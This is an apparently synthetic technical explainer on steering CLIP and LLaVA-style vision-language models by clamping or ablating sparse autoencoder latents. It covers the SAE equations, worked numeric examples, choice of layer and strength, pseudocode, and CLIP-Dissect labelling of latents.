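# Steering vision encoders and vision-language models through sparse autoencoder features

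## Image encoders, LLaVA-style models and sparse autoencoders

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a single number in the model's image encoder, the poem's subject gradually shifted from love to pencils.

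That number was the activation of one latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a vector from inside a larger model as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, plus a fixed bias. A latent is one unit of the SAE's hidden layer. When researchers train an SAE on an image encoder, the network that turns a picture into vectors, many of the latents each respond to one recognisable thing, such as parrots or koalas. Steering means setting such a latent by hand while the model runs. This can change what a LLaVA-style model writes about an image, or the label that CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and text, gives to a photograph. The effect depends on where in the model the vectors come from and what happens to them afterwards.

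### From pixels to tokens

These encoders are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch's pixel values into a list, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length. An image of H × W pixels, with patches P pixels on a side, yields HW/P² patches. The CLIP encoder that Pach and colleagues steered takes images 336 pixels square and uses 14-pixel patches, giving 24 × 24 = 576 patches. It is the size that Dosovitskiy and colleagues call "Large", with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

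These vectors are the patch tokens. The network adds a learned position embedding to each one, since nothing else records where the patch was in the image. It also puts an extra vector at the start of the sequence, the CLS token (short for "class"), which is initially the same for every image. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately. Both add their output to the token's existing vector. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they usually attach SAEs to it.

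By the last layer, the CLS token has collected information from all the patches, and its final state represents the whole image. The patch tokens still keep some of their local character. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that patches near the centre of the image activate more latents than patches at the edge, and that this pattern persists through the final layer. An edit to the patch tokens in a middle layer affects the CLS token only through attention in later layers.

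### How CLIP classifies an image

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. A linear projection at the end of each encoder maps its output into a shared space, where image and text vectors can be compared directly by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs, so every image had one matching text and 32,767 non-matching ones. Training raised the similarity of the matching pairs and lowered that of all the others.

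Nothing in this procedure involves a fixed list of categories. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone has to supply the list, and this is what "zero-shot" classification means. As Joseph and colleagues set it out, each class name goes into a template such as "A photo of a {class}", the text encoder turns the sentence into a vector, and the prediction for an image $I$ is the class $c$ with the highest similarity:

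$$\hat{c}(I)=\arg\max_{c}\ \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t_c)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t_c)\rVert}$$

Here $M_{\text{image}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders and $t_c$ is the filled-in template. With this method, Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an established image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They did so without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

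This arrangement is convenient for steering experiments because an edit inside the image encoder changes $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ but not the text vectors, so any change in the ranking of classes must come from the edit. Experimenters can also use as many texts as they like. Joseph and colleagues scored images against a vocabulary of thousands of words and based their measure of steerability on how the probabilities over those words shift.

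### How a LLaVA-style model reads an image

A LLaVA-style model uses the same kind of encoder but writes its answer freely instead of choosing from a list of candidate texts. In the pipeline Pach and colleagues describe, the image passes through the first layers of CLIP's encoder and comes out as a set of tokens. A small trained projector maps each token into the space of the language model's word embeddings, the vectors that normally stand for pieces of text. The language model then takes the projected tokens together with the user's question and writes the answer. Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5-7b, which uses Vicuna as its language model.

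The language model receives the image as a few hundred additional input vectors, called patch tokens, in the same format as words. It does not use the single summary vector that CLIP compares with text.

This difference matters when choosing an SAE, because there is little reason to expect one trained on whole-image summaries to suit individual patches. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLS tokens to study how cleanly latents separate concepts in CLIP. To steer LLaVA, they trained a separate SAE on two randomly chosen tokens from each ImageNet image, taken at layer 22.

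### The sparse autoencoder

A single neuron of the encoder makes a poor handle because it often responds to unrelated things, such as cellphones and rulers, and the usual explanation (the superposition hypothesis) is that the network represents each concept as a combination of neurons, so that every neuron takes part in several. An SAE tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activation vector $v$ with $d$ entries, for instance one patch token at one layer, and computes

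$$a=\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\right),\qquad \hat{v}=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}a+b.$$

The SAE subtracts a learned bias $b$ from the input vector, then multiplies the result by its encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ (not part of the image encoder) to get one number per latent. The function $\sigma$ makes most of those numbers zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns the few that remain into a vector of the original length, and adding $b$ back gives the reconstruction $\hat{v}$.

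The second equation is easier to read as a sum, which is how Joseph and colleagues write it:

$$v=\sum_{j} a_j\,n_j+b+e(v).$$

Each $n_j$ is a decoder vector, the direction in the encoder's activation space that latent $j$ adds when active, and $a_j$ is how much of it the SAE adds. The last term, $e(v)$, is the reconstruction error, the part of the original activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Steering means changing one $a_j$. If $n_j$ is the direction for pencils, increasing $a_j$ adds more of that direction to the token, regardless of what the image shows.

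An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its expansion factor is the ratio of that width to $d$. With $d$ = 1,024 and an expansion factor of 64, the SAE in the pencil experiment had 65,536 latents. Greater width gives the dictionary room for more specific entries, but a good part of the improvement over neurons evidently comes from the pressure towards sparsity. Pach and colleagues also trained an SAE with an expansion factor of 1, which had as many latents as the layer had neurons. About 90% of its latents still scored higher than the original neurons on a measure of how similar the images that activate a unit are.

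In the simplest version that pressure comes from the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(v)=\lVert v-\hat{v}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1,$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction, the second punishes large total activation, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In this version $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent in such an SAE never goes below zero by itself, so an experimenter who sets it to a negative value is feeding the decoder something that it did not meet in training.

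Two SAE variants recur in work on image encoders. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the sparsity directly, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. In Pach and colleagues' default grouping, an SAE with 65,536 latents has groups made up of the first 4,096, the first 12,288, the first 28,672 and all 65,536. The SAE they attached to LLaVA used both variants.

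Sparser SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately. In Matryoshka SAEs on the last layer of CLIP's encoder, the reconstruction captured 31.3% of the variance in the activations with a limit of one active latent, 66.8% with a limit of 20, and 74.9% with a limit of 50. Pach and colleagues chose 20. At that setting, $\hat{v}$ is missing a third of the variance before anyone edits a latent, so whether an experimenter adds the error term back matters a good deal.

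SAE activations are also less sparse for images than for text. Joseph and colleagues counted 300 to 700 active latents per patch in ReLU SAEs on CLIP's smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, against 20 to 50 per token in SAEs on the language model GPT-2. Even 700 is under 2% of the 49,152 latents in an SAE with an expansion factor of 64 on that encoder. Still, one or two latents rarely account for a whole patch, and editing one leaves hundreds of others active.

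The dictionary's contents also depend on the SAE's training images. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, while SAEs usually learn from ImageNet's 1.3 million, so a concept that rarely appears in ImageNet may get no latent of its own even if CLIP represents it well. Joseph and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they supplemented their general SAEs with others trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and Waterbirds (birds against land or water backgrounds) to get latents relevant to tasks on those datasets.

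Some researchers apply the SAE to CLIP's final embeddings, in the space that images and texts share. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) reports that the latents there often correspond to interpretable concepts, but that many are active only for images or only for text, so a latent that responds to photographs of dogs may not respond to the word "dog". SAEs on the image encoder's inner layers avoid this problem because no text passes through those layers, but their latents aren't connected to words, so someone has to work out what each one means.

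### Editing before the language model

An SAE can also be applied to the language model of a LLaVA-style system, where the activations already combine the image with the question. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) covers both image encoders and multimodal language models, and its exploratory experiments on the latter found evidence of representations shared between vision and language. Changing a shared latent would probably affect how the model handles both the word and the picture.

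An edit in the image encoder takes place before the language model processes any text. It changes only the image tokens that the language model receives, leaving the user's question, the system's instructions and the language model's weights as they were. The encoder never receives the question, so the same edit to the same image produces the same altered tokens whatever the user asks. Pach and colleagues suggest that such edits could filter out an unwanted concept before it reaches the language model.

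This position has a corresponding weakness, because language models also draw on associations learned from text. If a model mentions a fork because forks usually lie next to knives, and the photograph contains no fork, the visual tokens may contain no representation of a fork to suppress.

### Origins

SAEs were already a common tool for interpreting language models when Hugo Fry published a post on learning interpretable features in vision transformers in April 2024. Joseph and colleagues list it among the first efforts to extract such features from CLIP's image encoder. Two months later, Daujotas (2024) used an SAE for steering in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*. He trained it on CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet images, and only about 58,000 of its 163,840 latents ever became active. He changed latents in an image's embedding, added the reconstruction error back, and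 passed the result to Kandinsky 2.2, an open-source model that generates a picture from a CLIP embedding. Users could change the time of day in a photograph or move its subject into another one. When he applied 200 randomly sampled latents to a standard template image, a human rater judged that 88% of the resulting pictures clearly showed the intended change. In August he published *Case Study* with a live demonstration. Until then, the evidence was mostly pictures and people's judgments of them. Two papers from April 2025 introduced ways to measure the steering of encoders. Joseph and colleagues defined a steerability score for latents in CLIP's encoder and applied it to thousands of them. Pach and colleagues connected an SAE to LLaVA and measured how closely the model's one-word answers matched the images that most activate the edited latent.

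## Making the edit

Steering with an SAE takes place during a forward pass, the single run of the network from pixels to output. The experimenter picks a layer of the image encoder and an SAE trained on that layer's activations. The encoder processes the image up to that layer, producing one vector per token. The SAE turns each vector into latent activations, the experimenter overwrites one of them, and the SAE's decoder turns the result back into a vector of the original length. The edited tokens replace the originals, and the rest of the network runs on them. This includes the remaining layers and the comparison with text in CLIP, or the projector and the language model in a LLaVA-style model, where the language model uses the same edited tokens for every word it writes.

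The experimenter edits a latent after the step that sets most latents to zero. In a TopK SAE that keeps 20 latents, the one the experimenter wants to raise will usually be outside those 20, so setting it by hand makes it the twenty-first. Running the TopK step again would set the weakest of the others to zero, or the edited latent itself if its new value were small.

### The possible edits

Let $h$ be one token's activation vector, $z_j$ the activation of latent $j$, and $w_j$ its decoder vector. These are the $v$, $a_j$ and $n_j$ of the earlier equations, so the decomposition becomes $h=\sum_i z_i w_i+b+e$.

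Clamping replaces $z_j$ with a fixed value $c$ and leaves every other latent alone:

$$z'_j=c,\qquad z'_i=z_i\ \text{ for } i\neq j.$$

The usual way to insert a concept is to set $c$ well above any value the latent reaches on real images. Zero-ablation sets $c=0$, which removes exactly what the SAE had attributed to that latent, so it changes nothing on tokens where the latent was already zero.

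Clamping a latent below zero goes further than setting it to zero, because it subtracts the latent's decoder vector from the token. This can help because one latent seldom holds all of a concept. Other latents and the reconstruction error may carry part of it, and the subtraction can cancel some of what remains. Pach and colleagues used negative values to stop LLaVA from mentioning knives and a laptop that were in the photographs.

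The next option skips the latent's activation altogether and adds a fixed multiple $s$ of the decoder vector to the token:

$$h'=h+s\,w_j.$$

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used this method to edit the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. The method doesn't need the SAE's encoder when the model runs, because the experimenter takes only a direction from the SAE's decoder matrix. The edit itself is the same as in direction-based steering, where the vector comes from somewhere other than an SAE.

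One can also multiply the latent's own activation by a factor $\gamma$, as Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) did in *From Activation to Intervention*. A factor of 1 leaves the token unchanged, 0 zero-ablates the latent, and a negative factor makes the latent's activation on each token negative, in proportion to its original value. Multiplication cannot insert a concept into an image that lacks it, because the latent's activation is zero there and stays zero under any factor.

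Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, also tried a more drastic version that they call "unit vector" steering. They set the chosen latent to 50 and every other latent to zero, then decoded. The result is

$$h'=c\,w_j+b,$$

which is the same vector for every token of every image. Nothing of the picture remains, so this edit is no use for changing how a model describes a photograph. It is a way of testing what a latent does by itself. Kulkarni and colleagues compared it with the white-image test, where the other latents keep the values they take on a blank white image. Their measure was the cosine similarity between LLaVA's one-word answer and the name of the concept assigned to the latent, with both converted to vectors by a separate text model. Averaged over the latents of a standard SAE on LLaVA-1.5-7b's encoder, the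 score was 0.198 for the unit vector and 0.203 for the white image. On a second LLaVA model with a different encoder, the scores were 0.179 and 0.177. The latents that respond to a blank image evidently make little difference to the average score, and the white-image test is closer to how anyone would steer in practice.

### Full replacement or only the change

After overwriting a latent, the experimenter can pass on either of two vectors. Full replacement sends the SAE's output to the next layer:

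$$h'_{\text{full}}=\sum_i z'_i w_i+b.$$

This discards $e$, along with whatever it contained. The alternative is to leave the original token in place and add only the difference that the edit makes. When latent $j$ alone has changed, all the other terms cancel:

$$h'=h+(z'_j-z_j)\,w_j.$$

Substituting the decomposition of $h$ into this equation gives $h'_{\text{full}}+e$, so the two methods differ by the reconstruction error $e$, whatever the strength of the edit.

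A small example makes this concrete. Take a token with two entries, $h=(2.0,\,1.0)$, and an SAE with two latents, no bias, and decoder vectors $w_1=(1,\,0)$ and $w_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Suppose the SAE encodes the token as $z=(1.2,\,1.0)$. The reconstruction is

$$1.2\,(1,0)+1.0\,(0.6,0.8)=(1.8,\,0.8),$$

and the reconstruction error is $(2.0,1.0)-(1.8,0.8)=(0.2,\,0.2)$.

Now clamp latent 2 to 5. Full replacement gives $1.2\,(1,0)+5\,(0.6,0.8)=(4.2,\,4.0)$. Adding the change gives $(2.0,1.0)+(5-1)(0.6,0.8)=(4.4,\,4.2)$. The gap between them is (0.2, 0.2).

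The table repeats the calculation for other edits, and for a second token on which latent 2 is inactive. Token A is the token used above. Token B is $(1.5,\,0.2)$, which the SAE encodes as $(1.4,\,0)$, leaving an error of (0.1, 0.2).

| Edit to latent 2 | A, full replacement | A, change only | B, full replacement | B, change only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.8, 0.8) | (2.0, 1.0) | (1.4, 0.0) | (1.5, 0.2) |
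| Clamp to 5 | (4.2, 4.0) | (4.4, 4.2) | (4.4, 4.0) | (4.5, 4.2) |
| Zero-ablation | (1.2, 0.0) | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.4, 0.0) | (1.5, 0.2) |
| Clamp to −2 | (0.0, −1.6) | (0.2, −1.4) | (0.2, −1.6) | (0.3, −1.4) |
| Add $4w_2$ | – | (4.4, 4.2) | – | (3.9, 3.4) |
| Unit vector at 5 | (3.0, 4.0) | – | (3.0, 4.0) | – |

On token A, clamping the latent to 5 and adding $4w_2$ have the same result, because the latent started at 1 and both edits raise it by 4. On token B, the latent started at 0, so clamping moves the token by 5 times the decoder vector $w_2$, while the fixed vector still moves it by 4 times. Adding a vector shifts every token by the same amount, so patches that already showed some of the concept still stand out after the edit. Clamping removes those differences in the latent by setting it to the same level on every token.

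The methods differ more when removing a concept. Zero-ablating latent 2 with the error kept correctly leaves token B unchanged, since there was nothing to remove. Subtracting $w_2$ would have the same effect as zero-ablation on token A, but it would change token B to (0.9, −0.6), removing a concept the patch never had. Clamping to −2 has the same problem on token B. Full replacement changes token B from (1.5, 0.2) to (1.4, 0.0) even under zero-ablation, although the edit itself does nothing there.

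### The cost of full replacement

The reconstruction error in the example is small, with a length of about 0.28 against 1 for the vector that zero-ablation removes. In real SAEs, the error can be larger than the edit. Pach and colleagues' SAE misses a third of the variance on CLIP's last layer, so the length of its error is typically about 58% of a vector's distance from the average vector. Removing one of the 20 active latents will often move the vector by less than that. The error may hardly matter for a clamp at 100, because the edit is much larger, but when the edit is small, the error from full replacement can change the token more than the intended edit does.

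In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on CLIP's CLS token and compared several ways of using them for zero-shot classification. Replacing the last layer's CLS token with its unedited reconstruction lowered accuracy in all six combinations of three datasets and two CLIP models. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, accuracy fell from 61.07% to 58.22% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and from 56.64% to 36.33% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Multiplying all the active latents by 1.5 before decoding produced a gain on CIFAR-100 but recovered only a small part of the loss on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy rose to 39.49%.

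Their own method also amplifies the active latents, but keeps the original token. It decodes the latents once at $\gamma$ times their values and once unamplified, subtracts the second result from the first, and adds $\lambda$ times the difference to the token. Accuracy rose above the unmodified model's in all six combinations, reaching 64.52% on CIFAR-100 and 58.14% on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32. The two amplified versions may have run at different strengths, so the comparison is slightly imprecise. The plain reconstruction involves no amplification, so it shows that replacing the token is enough to lower accuracy.

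Chatzoudis and colleagues also worked out what happens to the error when the change alone goes forward. With $\alpha=\lambda(\gamma-1)$, amplifying all the active latents gives

$$h'=h+\alpha(h-b)-\alpha e.$$

The first two terms move the token away from $b$, which is close to the average activation. The error enters only through the last term, in proportion to the strength of the edit. However, a poor SAE can still lower accuracy when the edit keeps the original token and adds only the change. A single SAE trained on three datasets together reconstructed CUB-200, a collection of 200 bird species, worse than a constant guess at the mean would have. Steering with it this way lowered accuracy on CUB-200 by 2.95 points with ViT-B/32.

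Gu et al. added only the change, to keep the SAE's errors from mixing with the effect of the intended edit. Pach et al. and Kulkarni et al. used full replacement in their LLaVA experiments.

Full replacement has an advantage when the aim is suppression. If part of the knife concept sits in the reconstruction error, ablating the knife latent and adding only the change leaves that part in the token, whereas full replacement removes it along with everything else the SAE missed. Full replacement is also convenient for testing the dictionary, because everything the later layers receive has passed through the latents. But it requires a second baseline, the model's output when its tokens go through the SAE unedited, because otherwise a change in the answer could come from either the edit or the reconstruction.

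For most purposes, adding the change is the better default. It needs no more computation, and when the strength is set to make no change, it leaves the original model exactly as it was.

### Choosing the layer

Which tokens to edit, and at which layer, depends partly on the output the experimenter wants to change. A LLaVA-style model receives only the patch tokens from the vision encoder, so editing the CLS token at the layer that supplies them has no effect on the answer. In CLIP, an edit to only the patch tokens has to come before the last attention step to affect the output.

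Pach and colleagues placed their layer-22 SAE at the point where LLaVA takes its tokens from the encoder. The edited tokens pass only through the projector before reaching the language model, so no later encoder layer can dilute the change. Gu and colleagues edited the patch tokens one step earlier, at the input of the last layer. That layer then processes edited and unedited patches together, which may smooth the transitions between them, though Gu and colleagues don't test this.

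Editing an earlier layer gives the rest of the network more opportunity to use the edit, but also to undo it. The best evidence on which layer to edit comes from Joseph and colleagues, who zero-ablated groups of latents separately in each of the 12 layers of CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder. They were trying to stop CLIP from relying on a misleading cue, either hair colour when classifying celebrities by gender or the background when sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. For hair colour, the best layers were 7 and 8, counting from 0, where accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose by 3.3 points. For backgrounds, the best was layer 2, with a rise of 2.2 points, and ablation in six of the 12 layers did not change accuracy at all.

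Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse properties such as a background separate best in early layers, before the network mixes them with other things, while localised ones such as blond hair separate best in later layers. The results fit this idea only roughly. When they relaxed the selection rule to allow a drop of up to 4% in accuracy for the other groups, the best layers moved to 9 for hair and 5 for backgrounds. The best layer for backgrounds was still earlier than the one for hair, but two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

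Ferrando and colleagues compared steering in a middle layer of Gemma 3's image encoder with steering in a layer three-quarters of the way through. They steered each latent on a white image, asked the model to describe what it saw, and had an image generator draw pictures from the description. The score is how often those pictures activated the latent more than randomly chosen photographs did, with 0.5 being chance. Steering scored 0.675 in the middle layer and 0.773 in the later one. Descriptions that the model wrote without steering, from a latent's top-activating images, also scored higher in the later layer, rising from 0.723 to 0.782 when the images showed only the active patches. Some of the gain is probably because the later layer's latents are easier to put into words.

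The layer is therefore another setting to search over on validation data. For a LLaVA-style model, a sensible place to start is the point where the vision encoder's output passes to the language model. For CLIP, a middle layer is worth including in the search even if a later one seems the obvious choice.

### Choosing the tokens

Pach et al., Joseph et al., Kulkarni et al. and Ferrando et al. all applied their edits at every patch position. There is little alternative when inserting an object, because a latent for pencils is inactive throughout an image without pencils, so its activations don't indicate where to put one. But clamping the latent to one value across all 576 patches amounts to equally strong evidence of pencils everywhere in the image, a pattern that no photograph would produce. An experimenter who wants an object in one place can manually restrict the edit to a block of patches.

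When the concept is already in the image, the latent's activations show where. Gu and colleagues rank the patches by how active the latent is on each and edit only the smallest set that holds at least 80% of its total activation, with a minimum of four patches. If the latent is active on five patches, at 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the total is 12 and the threshold is 9.6. The first three patches hold 10, but the minimum raises the selection to four. Leaving the other patches unchanged keeps the edit from disturbing parts of the image that have little to do with the latent. Gu and colleagues need this precision because they decode the edited tokens back into a picture to see what the latent stands for.

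The rule is less suitable for suppression because it can leave up to a fifth of the latent's activation in place. Zero-ablation with the error kept needs no rule, since it doesn't change tokens where the latent is inactive. A negative clamp needs to be restricted to tokens where the latent is active, because it also changes inactive tokens, and an image may contain hundreds of them. The clamp to −2 in the table moved token B well away from its original position even though the latent was inactive there. Edits made under either restriction miss information that earlier attention layers have already copied into other patches under different latents, which may be why a broad edit sometimes succeeds where a narrow one fails.

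### Choosing the strength

The published strengths are not on the same scale, although they look as if they are. Chatzoudis and colleagues found their method worked best with $\lambda\gamma$ between 2 and 3. Kulkarni and colleagues clamped latents to 50, a value they attribute to Pach and colleagues, whose paper gives 100 for its one-word test. Joseph and colleagues used 150.

The value of 2 multiplies the activations the image produces, while the other three are fixed levels that don't depend on the image. How far the token moves depends on $\lambda(\gamma-1)$, so the multiplier alone doesn't determine it. For example, $\gamma=3$ with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1.5$ with $\lambda=2$ both give $\lambda\gamma=3$, but the first moves the token by 2 times the decoded activations and the second by 1 times.

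The clamped values aren't comparable with each other either, because a latent's units are arbitrary. In the worked example, dividing $w_2$ by ten to get (0.06, 0.08) and multiplying the latent's activation by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but latent 2's activation is now 10 instead of 1. Clamping it to 5, which used to raise it fivefold, now cuts it in half. Joseph and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing every decoder vector at length 1, so that raising a latent by 10 always moves the token by a distance of 10. Whether that distance is large or small still depends on the length of the encoder's token vectors, which differs between models and layers. Activation ranges also differ between latents within one SAE, so one latent may peak at 3 on real images and another at 60.

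The numbers also measure different things. Joseph and colleagues settled on 150 because higher values produced no further change in CLIP's output, not as a recommended setting, and they note that the threshold may vary with the SAE and the model. The effect probably levels off because a vision transformer rescales each token before every attention and feed-forward step, so only the token's direction matters once the added vector is much longer than everything else. In the example, clamping latent 2 to 150 with the error kept gives (91.4, 120.2), which points almost exactly along $w_2$, so a higher clamp would barely change the direction.

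Two units travel better between dictionaries. One is the size of the edit relative to the token,

$$r=\frac{|z'_j-z_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

For the clamp to 5 on token A, $r$ is 4 divided by 2.24, or about 1.8, so the edit is nearly twice as long as the token. Gu and colleagues use a similar measure when they steer with a combination of patch latents. They set the total change over the edited patches to a fraction of the combined length of all the patch vectors. In one comparison, the fraction was 0.03. The other unit is the latent's highest activation on a reference set of images, so a strength of 2 means twice that activation.

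After the edit, Chatzoudis and colleagues rescale the token to its original length, so that a stronger edit doesn't produce a longer token. For token A clamped to 5, this turns (4.4, 4.2) into about (1.62, 1.54). At CLIP's last layer, rescaling should not change the predicted class, since cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. It matters more in an inner layer, where an oversized token would outweigh what later layers add to it.

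Experimenters have to find the strength by testing. Ferrando and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set of 500 of the SAE's 8,192 latents. Using a separate set helps avoid overstating how well the method works. If an experimenter tries ten strengths on each latent and reports the best result for each, some of the successes will be luck.

A workable routine is to draw a few hundred latents at random and try each at several strengths, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 times its highest normal activation. At each strength, the experimenter records how far the output has moved towards the latent's concept and how much of the rest of the answer is preserved. The right setting is usually the lowest strength at which the first measure stops rising quickly, provided the second hasn't dropped sharply. The experimenter then uses that strength for every latent in the real test. It will be too weak for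 some latents and too strong for others, but it gives a realistic estimate of what steering does without hand-tuning. For mild edits, the strengths tried can probably be widely spaced, because Chatzoudis and colleagues found that a broad range of settings gave close to the best accuracy.

The same runs should include random vectors of the same length as the real edit, because adding a large enough vector in any direction will change the text a model generates. Ferrando and colleagues did this for 1,000 latents. On their test with generated images, the true decoder vectors scored 0.691 and the random ones scored 0.439, slightly below chance.

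### The procedure in pseudocode

In the code below, `T` is the set of tokens to edit, `j` the latent, `c` the clamped value, `w[j]` the latent's decoder vector, and `s` the multiple of that vector. Setting `c` to 0 zero-ablates the latent, and `c` can also be negative.

```
h = encoder_up_to_layer(image)        # one vector per token
z = sae.encode(h)                     # latents, after ReLU or TopK

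if edit == "clamp, add only the change":
    for t in T:
        h[t] = h[t] + (c - z[t][j]) * w[j]

if edit == "clamp, full replacement":
    for t in T:
        z[t][j] = c
    h = sae.decode(z)                 # the error is lost on every token

if edit == "add a fixed vector":      # does not use z
    for t in T:
        h[t] = h[t] + s * w[j]

if edit == "unit vector":
    set every entry of z to 0
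    for every token t:
        z[t][j] = c
    h = sae.decode(z)

output = rest_of_model(h)
```

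## Finding the latent and checking what it does

The pseudocode takes the latent's index `j` as given, but training an SAE does not label its latents. Someone who wants to steer towards pencils has to find the pencil latent among tens of thousands of candidates, and some concepts have no latent. Researchers search by viewing the images that activate a latent most, by matching its activations to words, or by comparing its activations on two sets of images.

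These searches show what a latent responds to, but not how its decoder vector affects the rest of the model. A latent can respond to one thing and push the output towards another, so a promising candidate also needs a test in which the experimenter edits it and looks at the result.

### Looking at the top images

The oldest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the encoder and the SAE, rank them by how strongly they activate a latent, and look at the first few. An SAE on patch tokens gives one activation per patch, so the experimenter has to combine these into one score per image. Ferrando and colleagues take the mean over all $T$ patches,

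$$S_j(I)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,j}(I),$$

and keep the five images with the highest scores. The mean favours images in which the concept fills the frame. With 576 patches, a photograph where a latent reaches 10 on four patches scores 0.07, while one where it sits at 0.1 on every patch scores 0.1 and ranks higher. For small objects such as pencils, the maximum over patches is probably the better choice.

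A bigger problem is that the top images can't distinguish between things that occur together in photographs. Ferrando and colleagues showed a language model the top images for one latent, and it described a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. When they steered the same latent on a blank white image, the model described a dense tangle of thin branches with dark berries. Photographs of perched birds nearly always include the perch, so the top images fit a bird latent and a branch latent equally well. Looking at more images doesn't help if birds and branches also occur together in the rest of the collection.

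A map of the active patches settles some of these cases, because a latent for branches should be active along the branch and not on the bird. But it can't distinguish properties that share the same patches. Gu and colleagues describe a latent whose top images show birds with pale tail feathers. The latent could represent the tail's colour, pose or prominence, or the bird being in flight, and all of these would highlight much the same region.

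### Matching activations to words

Inspecting images manually is slow when an SAE has 65,536 latents. CLIP-Dissect, a method Oikarinen and Weng (2022) developed for ordinary neurons, automatically assigns a word or phrase to each unit. It needs probing images, which can be unlabelled, and a list of candidate labels, which can be any text. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

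The first step uses CLIP to measure how well each label fits each image. With $I_i$ as CLIP's vector for image $x_i$ and $T_m$ as its vector for label $t_m$, the method fills a table with one row per image and one column per label:

$$P_{i,m}=I_i\cdot T_m.$$

The second step runs the same images through the model under study and records the activation of unit $j$ on each, averaged over positions in the image. This gives a list $q_j$ with one number per image. In the third step, the method compares $q_j$ with every column of $P$ and picks the label whose column matches best:

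$$\text{label}(j)=t_{m^*},\qquad m^*=\arg\max_m\ \text{sim}(t_m,q_j;P).$$

If a latent is high on the images that CLIP matches with "pencil" and low on the others, the label is "pencil".

Much depends on the similarity function. Cosine similarity between the two lists works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images on which the unit is barely active. Oikarinen and Weng got the best results with a measure they call SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information):

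$$\text{sim}=\log\prod_i\bigl[1+p(x_i\in B_j)\,(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1)\bigr]-\lambda\log p(t_m).$$

Here $B_j$ is the set of images that activate unit $j$ highly, and $p(x_i\in B_j)$ is the probability that image $x_i$ belongs to it. The factor in brackets is $p(t_m\mid x_i)$, the probability of the label given the image, if the image certainly belongs to $B_j$, and 1 if it certainly doesn't, in which case the image has no influence. The last term penalises labels that are likely whatever the image.

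Suppose one image belongs to $B_j$ with probability 1, another with probability 0.5, and the rest with probability 0. If "bird" has probability 0.6 on the first image and 0.5 on the second, its product is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If "branch" has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, its product is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so "bird" scores higher. But if birds are common in the probing images, "bird" might have an overall probability of 0.5 and "branch" only 0.1. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty divides each product by that overall probability, which gives 0.9 for "bird" and 2.1 for "branch", so "branch" now has the higher score. The penalty can therefore correct for a concept that is common throughout the collection, but it can't separate two concepts that always appear together.

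To measure CLIP-Dissect's accuracy, Oikarinen and Weng labelled the final-layer neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct label is the class name. They scored each label by its similarity to that name in a sentence-embedding model. With 20,000 candidate words and ImageNet images, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.526, while two earlier methods averaged 0.295 and 0.279. Its score fell to 0.416 with only 3,000 words and rose to 0.975 with just the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Replacing the ImageNet probing images with the small ones in CIFAR-100 lowered the score from 0.526 to 0.366.

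The label therefore depends on both the latent and the experimenter's choices. The method always returns the best entry on the list, even when none fits. For 500 randomly chosen hidden neurons, the descriptions were a good match in 65.5% of cases. SAE latents are usually more selective than neurons, so they should be easier to label, but that figure doesn't show how much easier.

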